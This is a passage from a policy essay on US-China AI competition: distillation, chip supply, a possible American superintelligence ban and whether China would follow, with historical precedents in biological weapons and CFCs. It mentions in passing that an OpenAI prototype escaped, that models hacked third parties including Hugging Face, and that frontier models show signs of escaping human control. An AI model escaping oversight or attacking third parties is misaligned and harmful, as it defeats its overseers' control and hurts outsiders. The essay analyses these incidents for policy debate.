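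The 15% attributed to Claude is a guess about K3's surprising scores, not its total ability, most of which comes from the ordinary work of training a very large model. Leech attributes another 65% to things that may make K3 look better than it is. If those are excluded, Claude accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or about 43%. Mowshowitz thinks K3's size explains many of its gains.

### What Chinese laboratories could do alone

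Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to the House in April that distillation can improve models only "to a limited extent". In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan points to methods that Chinese laboratories developed because they were short of chips. DeepSeek devised a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that needs less computation, and Zhipu adopted it. Moonshot's version handles texts of up to a million tokens with much less computation. Moonshot's announcement of K3 describes two further changes to the model's design.

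Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which puts the Chinese case, argues that nobody can distil a design of this kind. That is largely right, because a model's answers show what it can do but reveal little about how its developers built it. American companies have borrowed Chinese work too. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model went into the Chinese base. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported more such products in July.

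Reinforcement learning also weakens the case that Chinese laboratories depend on American models. In the post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning. Distilled answers help a model get started, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without them, though less efficiently. The researcher does not expect losing access to American models to hamper Chinese laboratories "massively", because they could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, much as American laboratories pay theirs.

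That replacement may take longer than the post suggests. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading laboratories, reports that China has no developed industry selling such data. One team tried Chinese suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor. Interconnected still considers this easy to solve compared with making advanced chips, and expects that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, mainly for start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. It thinks technology giants such as Alibaba need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses, although the American agencies named Alibaba in September.

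Lambert and the Zyphra researcher think distillation matters less than it used to. Lambert adds that the strongest models are often not the best teachers, and that developers can distill open-weight models instead. If that is right, Chinese laboratories could get much of the benefit of distillation from one another's models after American models stopped improving.

Chips would limit Chinese laboratories more. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of it in 2025, according to Chan. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to make 500,000. But Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, so many of the advanced chips they produce are faulty and the rest are expensive. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term without halting it, and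 to speed up its chip industry later. Since laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, a country with far fewer chips would probably find new methods more slowly, even with researchers as good as America's.

### The argument for slowing the world without a treaty

Anthropic and the Trump administration say that Chinese models progress by drawing on American ones, and they use this to justify stricter controls. *America First*, a 2026 essay in the online newsletter mtslive, uses the same claim to argue for restraint. It reasons that if the claim is true, slowing public American models would slow Chinese models as well, and the United States could slow the whole world without a treaty. Laboratories that depend on the frontier to make progress would not necessarily take over when the frontier slowed, the essay argues.

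This is a problem for people who believe both that China depends on American models and that it would race ahead if America paused. Kratsios said that Moonshot had stolen American technology, and Bessent said seven weeks later that the United States could not pause because China would not. The two claims are compatible if a Chinese company can use American work to catch up and then continue slowly on its own. But anyone who believes both should expect China to advance more slowly after an American halt.

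The essay's evidence is thin, as its author admits: "Mostly, I have a few interesting tweets." One of them is Leech's estimate, which attributes only 15% of K3's surprising gains to Claude and so supports the argument less than the author suggests. The author calls the conclusion speculation and wants somebody to measure how much each foreign model depends on the public abilities of American ones. The essay also discusses pacing American models rather than banning them, and its author does not favour an immediate global slowdown.

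### A follower with nobody to follow

Suppose Chinese laboratories depend on American ones and are six months behind, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the United States stops, China keeps its old speed for six months, because what American laboratories have already made public is enough for it to reach the point where they stopped. After that, China has nothing left to copy and advances only as fast as it can on its own.

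These estimates assume that China reaches the old frontier six months after the halt and then has nothing left to copy. If copying had provided 80% of its speed, China would then advance at a fifth of its former pace, and a year after the halt it would be 1.2 months' worth of progress beyond the old frontier. If copying had provided half its speed, it would be 3 months' worth beyond. Without the halt, the United States would have been 12 months' worth beyond.

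| Share of China's speed that came from copying | World's best model after one year | After two years | Time until someone is 24 months' worth beyond the old frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 months' worth beyond | 3.6 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 4.5 years |
| 15% | 5.1 | 15.3 | 2 years 10 months |
| None | 6 | 18 | 2.5 years |
| No American halt | 12 | 24 | 2 years |

In the rows for 80% and 50%, the halt removes at least three quarters of the world's progress in the first year, which is consistent with Holly Elmore's claim that an American pause slows the countries that imitate it. But China takes the lead after six months in every case, as Mike Johnson fears. Someone who worries mainly about uncontrolled superintelligence could accept that trade if the share is high, because the world gains years. If the share is 15%, which is Leech's figure for something slightly different,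 the world gains ten months.

China's rate of progress is unlikely to stay constant. Mowshowitz expects the change from following to leading to be difficult, expensive and slow even if America paused, so the rate might be low at first. It could then rise as Chinese companies paid for their own data and got more chips, or if AI systems took over more of the research. Catching up might also take more or less than six months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post by scaling01, notes that a gap is usually measured by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's, not by how long the follower will need to match the leader's current one.

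The example offers less support for a short pause. In the earlier slack calculation, each month of an American pause also delayed China by part of a month. Here China does not slow down until it has caught up, so a four-month pause would use up two thirds of a six-month lead without delaying China. In practice China would probably slow down earlier, as it ran out of things to copy, but a pause no longer than the lead would still benefit least from China's dependence on Western laboratories.

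The example also requires every leading laboratory to stop. If Britain halted Google DeepMind alone, Chinese companies could keep learning from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Keeping models private

American laboratories could instead keep developing new models but stop releasing them. *America First* raises this possibility when it says that releasing new abilities more slowly need not slow progress inside the companies much. If China can copy only what is public, it would advance just as it would if the laboratories stopped entirely. But after a year, the best private American model would be 12 months of progress beyond the old frontier. The American lead would have grown from 6 months to 9 if half of China's speed had come from copying, or to 10.8 if 80% had. If copying had contributed nothing, the lead would still be 6 months.

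This arrangement would suit people who worry about Chinese power or about criminals using the latest models. It would do little for people who worry about loss of control, because companies would still be building the systems those people fear, and an unreleased model can escape, as OpenAI's prototype did in July. The American and British bills would not allow the arrangement for the systems they prohibit, because they ban development as well as release.

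Secrecy would also be expensive. In the example, the best model on sale after six months would be Chinese, and American companies would be paying for research with no new products to sell. They might let selected customers use the models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 still matched that model at building attacks after roughly the usual lag. This was not a clean test of secrecy, since Anthropic was selling Fable to the public by July.

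Secrecy would not close the other channels either. Researchers would still change jobs, and thieves would have more reason to steal the private models. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them hard but possible to steal. A Chinese laboratory that obtained them would catch up with the private models at once, without distillation.

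## Would China follow a Western example?

Chinese laboratories would probably overtake a United States that stopped for good, even if they slowed down once they had no American models left to copy. Supporters of a domestic ban therefore hope that Beijing would decide to stop too. In the worked example, an American government that puts the risk of losing control of AI at 50% needs a 15% chance of China stopping to justify a ban, and one that puts the risk at 10% needs a 49% chance. No leading country has banned superintelligence, so the only evidence is indirect and comes from what Chinese officials say, which rules they write and how they behave in talks with Washington. By early December 2026 Xi Jinping was calling for human control of AI more readily than Donald Trump, but no published Chinese rule limited how capable a company's models could become.

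### Reassurance

In the trust dilemma described earlier, each country would rather stop if the other did, but keeps going because it doubts that the other will. An American ban would remove some of that doubt if Chinese officials believed it.

Talk alone has not convinced them. When Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, Qi reported in the Global Times. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, told the newspaper that warnings about runaway AI were a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Guo speaks for the government, but the Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by the party's main newspaper, and the experts it quotes express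 views that the party is happy to print, not necessarily government policy. Neither Guo nor the experts said what China would do if American companies stopped.

Chinese critics would find a law harder to dismiss than an essay. Ma Jihua, the telecoms analyst who predicted in the same article that no company would really slow down, would have to account for a statute with 20-year prison terms. Much of the Chinese hostility was also to the tighter controls on chips and distillation that Amodei wanted along with the slowdown. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. Beijing has not yet seen a ban that binds American laboratories and leaves Chinese ones alone. Chinese officials would still wonder whether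 such a ban covered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and they would have no right to inspect them.

### Proof that the danger is real

Restraint could also change Chinese views of the technology itself. Helen Toner, the Georgetown researcher who testified to the Senate about distillation, thinks the United States could influence China a great deal by being honest about the dangers it sees and how it is responding to them. She called the attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and let the Chinese side ask questions.

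Some of the record fits her view. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a preview of the May summit, credited Anthropic's Mythos model with putting AI safety back on the US-China agenda. In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked third parties, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026). In November Qiushi, the theory journal of the party's Central Committee, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the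 LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Given the journal's standing, its editors would not print such a warning carelessly. But its essays explain the party's thinking to officials and do not commit the government to anything.

Chinese concern about human control of AI came before the American incidents, though the incidents may have made Chinese officials more specific about it. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", and his speech has more authority than anything in Qiushi by another author. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack four days later.

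Showing China the evidence doesn't require a ban either. OpenAI's account of its escaped models is public, and anyone in Beijing can read it. A ban would add proof that the American government believed the evidence strongly enough to give something up, which no briefing can supply. But the same evidence can also make dangerous models more attractive, since a general would want a model that can break into a well-defended company unaided, even though a safety researcher would see it as a warning.

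### The charge of hypocrisy

Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the coming AI talks. Its two principles were that the talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that if the United States wants to discuss rules, "it must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". The broadcaster named Anthropic and asked why Washington did not investigate such companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress worked from an English translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. A broadcaster's post has less standing than a foreign ministry statement, and officials can disown it, which is partly why governments use such posts to try out a position.

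The Center for American Progress thinks that the United States has already met most of the demand through its restrictions on Anthropic's models, state investigations of OpenAI and the audits planned in Illinois. That is a generous reading, because the audits are more than a year away and the administration keeps its testing framework secret, so nobody in Beijing can check whether it binds anyone. A published law banning superintelligence would meet the demand much better.

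But the post set a condition for talking about rules and did not promise that China would adopt them once the Americans had gone first. A ban would remove an obstacle to agreement if Beijing meant the complaint seriously, but if the complaint was an excuse, a ban would expose it as one and Beijing could find another.

### Pressure on partners

A country that had outlawed superintelligence at home could ask others to do the same, which might leave China as one of the few still building it. The US is currently asking for the opposite. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the US pressed the G20 to take a hands-off approach to AI. In July, according to the same article, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and describe attempts to build rivals from scratch as a waste of money.

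At the July conference, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity". Governments that get free models and training from China have little reason to criticise it. They might object if Chinese systems began to cause accidents abroad, and Beijing cares how it looks to them, but their pressure seems the weakest way for an American ban to influence China by example. Miotti's plan to restrict the supply of chips relies on force more than persuasion, and Washington could pursue it without a ban.

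### Free-riding and the lost bargaining chip

The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. The center thinks the party probably sees the greatest danger in an American lab rushing out a model under competitive pressure, because the party believes it has its own labs under control.

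If the party thinks that the danger comes from reckless Americans, it has good reason to welcome an American ban but little reason to copy it. The ban would remove the danger as the party sees it, and Chinese companies could carry on under supervision that their government trusts. Campaigners who argue that the danger comes mainly from American laboratories should expect this response, because they would be confirming what Beijing already believes. To get China to adopt a ban too, they also have to persuade it that its own superintelligence would be just as uncontrollable. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's "willingness to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety" as low, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

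Bessent said in May that China discusses AI with the United States "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Clawdbytes, 2026). If he was right, the United States might also lose its bargaining position by adopting a ban.

The dates support Bessent less well than the quotation suggests. If the American lead in AI made China willing to talk, the talks should have gone best when that lead was largest. In November 2023, when the best American models were far ahead of Chinese ones, Xi and Joe Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI. The two sides met in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. But they held no direct talks on AI safety in the two years before the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). By the time of the summit, the gap on public rankings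 had almost closed.

In April, Mythos gave the United States a hacking model that China could not match. Beijing may have come to talk because it feared what the Americans had, or because it concluded that such models are dangerous whoever has them. An American halt would weaken the first motive and strengthen the second. There is some evidence for the second motive. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building attacks in August, and China still agreed to a channel for AI incidents in September. It would have had less reason to agree if it had come only because it was behind in hacking. But this is one case, and the talks also served a wider thaw over trade.

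### The September summit and the November round

During a three-day visit to Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The White House then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups mattered more than the summit's lack of breakthroughs.

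The announcement did not explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An American administration that objects to international rules in principle can hardly use its own restraint to persuade China to accept them.

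The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

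Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and three accounts of the result differ.

- Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, as the Russian state agency reported in Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).
- Bessent described a narrower agreement on military AI. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and at another that AI should not launch "major" operations alone, which is a much weaker rule.
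- The official Chinese report, by the Xinhua journalists 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, gives AI one sentence from Xi, his call for coordination and human control, which comes after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecoms fraud.

The Chinese report mentions no joint rules, military agreement, dialogue or incident channel, but it does record that the leaders agreed to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In it, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and only Trump speaks of "super intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both would use the new term.

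EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. The accounts by Bessent and Xinhua also don't report any exchange of testing methods, which Bessent had led people to expect.

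American officials have claimed more than Chinese ones before. After the 2023 summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement on AI talks vaguer than the White House's, so a claim that Beijing has agreed to something deserves little weight until a Chinese document confirms it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) had warned that leaders can endorse talks and still end up with "a channel rather than a process" if no capable agencies do the work in between. That describes the outcome fairly well as of early December.

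### What Chinese law restrains

China regulates AI companies more heavily than the United States does, so some campaigners expect it to accept limits. Its rules already require labels on AI-generated content and testing before a model's public release, as Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Since 2023, some AI projects have also needed an ethics review during research, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Such a review is closer to what a ban would need, because a system can escape before release.

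These rules were mostly written for other problems. The pre-release checks cover safety and political content, and Hajdari notes that they do not extend to changes made after release. A state think tank's safety benchmark included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but its May 2025 update reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations. China's 2025 revision of its cybersecurity law added a provision on AI that put no new binding duties on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The national standards committee for cybersecurity published the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, but such frameworks are voluntary guidance for companies.

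A broader law may be coming. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Scholars have circulated drafts. One senior legal scholar wants the central government to have the power to pause the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This power would resemble the home secretary's emergency powers in the British bill, but the Chinese government has not said that its law will include it.

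The export controls that Beijing proposed on 16 October would restrict where AI technology goes, so a Chinese company could comply fully and still train the most powerful model it could afford. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, and would require approval for deploying restricted models abroad. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it leaves out access through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Concordia AI's newsletter concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

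Chinese companies have taken some small safety steps on their own. The newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's offensive hacking. Zhipu's staged launch of GLM-5.3 comes closest to an observed case of a Chinese company following a Western example. It resembled Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview four months earlier, but nobody has shown that Zhipu was copying Anthropic, and Zhipu's restriction lasted only two weeks.

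### Would Beijing enforce its own ban?

For China to follow a Western example, the government in Beijing would have to decide on a ban, and companies in Hangzhou and Shenzhen would then have to obey it. China's AI regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns, and as of 2025 their enforcement was selective and uneven. They answer to the party and the ministries above them, so a regulator who objected to a favoured company could not appeal to anyone independent.

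Local officials could also undermine enforcement, because they earn promotion for growth and investment and may regard an AI laboratory as a regional champion. After the central government issued an air pollution plan in 2013, authorities in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions, switching off monitors and delaying enforcement. They stopped only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Companies have evaded rules too. The retailer Pinduoduo built apps that exploited Android flaws to collect excessive data and interfere with rivals, and its internal oversight was too weak to prevent this. A laboratory could evade a cap on training by splitting a run into pieces below the limit or by using smuggled chips that appear on no register.

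The same system can act fast when the leadership cares. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. China's civil nuclear industry also has a reputation for competent regulation, even though its regulators sit inside party-led ministries, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside them. Leaders who believed that superintelligence could overthrow the party would presumably treat it as seriously as a reactor or a bank run, and more seriously than they treated smog in 2013. Weak enforcement is therefore mainly a worry if China adopts a half-hearted ban to please foreigners or regain access to chips.

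Supporters of a Western ban must meet a higher standard if Chinese bans can leak. Suppose a quarter of Chinese bans would fail to stop the dangerous project. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% needs a 15% chance that China really stops, and therefore a 20% chance that Beijing passes a law. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the leaks raise the required chance of a law from 49% to about 65%.

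### What the promising signals are worth

In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (April 2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also drafted the treaty described earlier, collected the best evidence it could find of Chinese goodwill. Some of it is impressive. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Li Qiang, the premier, called in July 2025 for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

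The strongest warnings on the list come from scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, so they have some access to officials, but neither can order a company to stop. Higher-ranking speakers use more general language. The main exception is the Qiushi essay, which was published after MIRI's collection.

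None of the officials on MIRI's list offers to stop if the United States stops first. They ask for rules negotiated among many countries, usually through the United Nations. Their statements support the case for a treaty, which MIRI favors, more than the expectation that China would copy an American law. MIRI was looking for promising signals, so its list omits unpromising ones such as Alibaba's stated aim of building a superintelligence.

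Some invented numbers show how far statements like these should move anyone. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that China would follow an American ban. A China that would follow might make such statements 90% of the time. A China that would not follow might make them 60% of the time, because they cost nothing and make American refusals look bad. Having heard them, the observer should put the chance at

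(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

That is a real increase, but it is still just short of the 15% needed at a 50% risk. Suppose instead that Beijing put a binding limit on its own laboratories' training runs before any deal. It might do this 30% of the time if it would follow a Western example, and 2% of the time if it would not. The same calculation then raises the observer's estimate from 10% to above 60%, far more than another dozen speeches would.

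### Conduct that would settle the question

If the United States passed a ban, slower Chinese progress would be weak evidence that China was following its example, because Chinese laboratories might slow down anyway without new American models to copy. Observers would need to check whether the Chinese government had ordered restrictions.

| How a ban might influence China | Conduct that would support the claim | Conduct that would count against it |
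|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Beijing caps its own largest training runs, or offers inspections, within months | Officials still call the ban a containment plan after American laboratories have visibly stopped |
| Proof of danger | Beijing reports an escape from a Chinese laboratory, or forbids companies to hand AI research over to AI | The armed forces or security services take over the leading projects |
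| Ending the charge of hypocrisy | Beijing accepts joint testing once American rules are public and binding | Beijing meets the concession with a new precondition |
| Pressure on partners | Members of the Shanghai organisation adopt limits and ask China to match them | Those members compete to host the laboratories that left the United States |

Free-riding by China would show up quickly. Chinese companies would hire researchers American laboratories had let go, buy the chips those laboratories no longer needed, and receive more state money.

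Washington could test whether China would follow on a smaller scale, without giving up any of its lead. The Chinese proposals before the September talks included "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. The administration could publish its testing framework, show that it binds American companies, and then ask Beijing to open Chinese models to the same tests. The Center for American Progress suggests another way, in which both countries publish their research on controlling AI. It thinks the United States might gain even if only it published, because Chinese developers could build the methods into the open-weight models that people everywhere use.

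China's own AI law will provide evidence of whether it would follow an American ban, whether or not the United States passes one. If the final text lets the central government halt a dangerous training run, Beijing will have the means to follow such a ban, and perhaps a reason to propose a ban itself. If the law covers only content, labels and exports, China will still have no law that could stop a Chinese laboratory from building superintelligence, despite Xi's call for human control.

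## What happened when states restrained themselves first

Whether China would copy an American ban is uncertain, but governments have given up weapons, weapons tests and profitable chemicals before their rivals agreed to do the same. In six such cases since 1958, rivals followed within days, followed years later, refused, or signed a treaty and secretly broke it.

### Osgood's method for going first

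The psychologist Charles Osgood made the best-known argument for going first in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He compared the arms race to two men on opposite sides of a balanced seesaw. Whenever one steps outward, the other has to step outward too, until both are standing at the ends and neither dares to move. Osgood wanted one of them to take a small step inward and give the other a chance to do likewise. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government using it would:

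1. Announce that it plans a series of steps to reduce tension, so that the rival does not mistake the first one for a trick.
2. Announce each step in advance, with a date, and invite the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing.
3. Take the step on that date whether or not the rival has promised anything, and choose steps that the rival can check.
4. Keep enough weapons to retaliate against an attack, so that no single step puts the country in danger.
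5. Continue with small steps for a while even if the rival does nothing.
6. Take bigger steps if the rival responds, and answer any attempt to exploit the restraint firmly but in proportion.

Osgood's method assumes that the rival is arming mainly out of fear. If the rival is arming in order to win, the state that moved first learns this after giving up little. The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill differs because it would take one very large step at the start and leave nothing to withhold if China did not respond. Eli Lifland's temporary pause, with its threat to resume, is closer to Osgood's method, but that method would still begin with something smaller, such as opening one American laboratory to foreign inspectors.

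### Hoel's warning

In a 1991 paper, the economist Michael Hoel analysed what happens when one of two countries that share a pollution problem cuts its pollution first. Each extra tonne then does less harm, so the other country has slightly less reason to limit its own pollution. Total pollution still falls, but by less than the first country's cut. If the two countries later negotiate, the early cut also leaves the other country better off should the talks fail, so it can hold out for a deal in which it does less. Hoel showed that total pollution could end up higher than if the first country had waited.

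In an invented example, two countries can each cut up to 10 units of pollution. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 4 and gives each country a benefit of 3, so neither gains by cutting alone. If both cut all 10, each receives 60 in benefits at a cost of 40, a net gain of 20.

If country A binds itself to cut 6 units before the talks and the talks then fail, country B gains 18 without cutting anything. The full bargain would give B only 20, so B can demand a deal in which it cuts less. A standard rule for predicting bargains picks the deal that maximises the product of the two countries' gains from agreeing. Under that rule, A cuts 10 units and B cuts about 6.7, so total cuts are about 16.7 units instead of 20.

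The early cut still helps if the talks fail, because A cuts 6 units when nobody would otherwise have cut any. If the early cut doesn't change the odds of a deal, waiting is better only when the talks have more than about a 64% chance of succeeding. Hoel's argument is therefore strongest when a deal is likely. The US and China are not close to a binding deal on AI, so for now the argument counts only weakly against an American ban. The argument also depends on A being unable to reverse its cut. If A could start polluting again when the talks failed, B would no longer get 18 for nothing. Osgood's small, reversible steps therefore avoid most of the problem.

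### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks, although no other country had agreed to do the same. The United States gave up little. American officials had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful, the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon allowed research on defences such as vaccines to continue.

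Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971 (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and it took effect in 1975. Historians disagree about whether the British draft provided for inspections, but the final treaty did not. The U.S. Senate moved more slowly than Nixon and ratified neither the convention nor the older Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, during his first term, according to the U.S. State Department.

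At the end of 1971, the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to start. A senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed much of this. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev as many as 15 times to close the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

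The Soviet biological weapons programme began in the 1920s, so the American decision did not cause it. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes much of its expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for Soviet biology. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Some defence ministry officials thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with nuclear missiles, and Zilinskas thinks the American closure might have strengthened their view. But Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, wanted to expand it, and probably argued that the Americans had simply moved their work to companies and universities.

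The KGB also told Soviet scientists in briefings that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. When a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the US Army had made the American renunciation harder to believe by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that a secret programme was continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

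The Soviet response to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is discouraging for people who expect China to copy an American ban. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were nearly useless, but powerful people in Moscow disagreed, and their opinion determined what the Soviet Union did. A Chinese general or scientist who wanted funding could likewise oppose a ban by claiming that American companies had hidden their superintelligence projects. The Soviet programme continued even after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. China's leaders would fear a superintelligence that could overthrow them far more than a local accident, but only if they believed in the danger beforehand.

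The United States lost little by giving up its biological weapons first, and it would probably have gained nothing by keeping them. Campaigners for a ban can fairly say the same of a superintelligence that nobody could control. But the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty for two decades without causing a global catastrophe, whereas a single secret AI project could cause one if superintelligence is as dangerous as campaigners think.

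### Aerosol cans and the ozone treaty

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Sweden and the United States were among the first countries to restrict them. In March 1978 American regulators banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, though manufacturers could still use them in aerosols for some other purposes, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Manufacturers had cheaper propellants, so the ban cost consumers little.

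Other producers did not follow quickly. The European Community capped its production capacity and cut its use in aerosols by 30%, but resisted a full ban. Worldwide production fell, then rose again in the 1980s as industry found more uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foams and electronics. Formal negotiations for a treaty began only in December 1986, after scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nine months later, in September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Every country has since ratified it, and the ozone layer is recovering.

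DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation but later backed the treaty. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, a group that studies rapid environmental change, this was partly because the American aerosol ban had spurred the development of alternatives that DuPont could export to Europe. The ban probably was not planned with this effect in mind.

The prospect of further American restrictions also helped the treaty. Ronald Reagan's cabinet fought over it, and the State Department warned that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the government to impose cuts on American companies alone, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Reagan's economists also calculated that the benefits of freezing CFC production and cutting it by 20% would be about 100 times the costs. Reagan overruled the sceptics in June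 1987.

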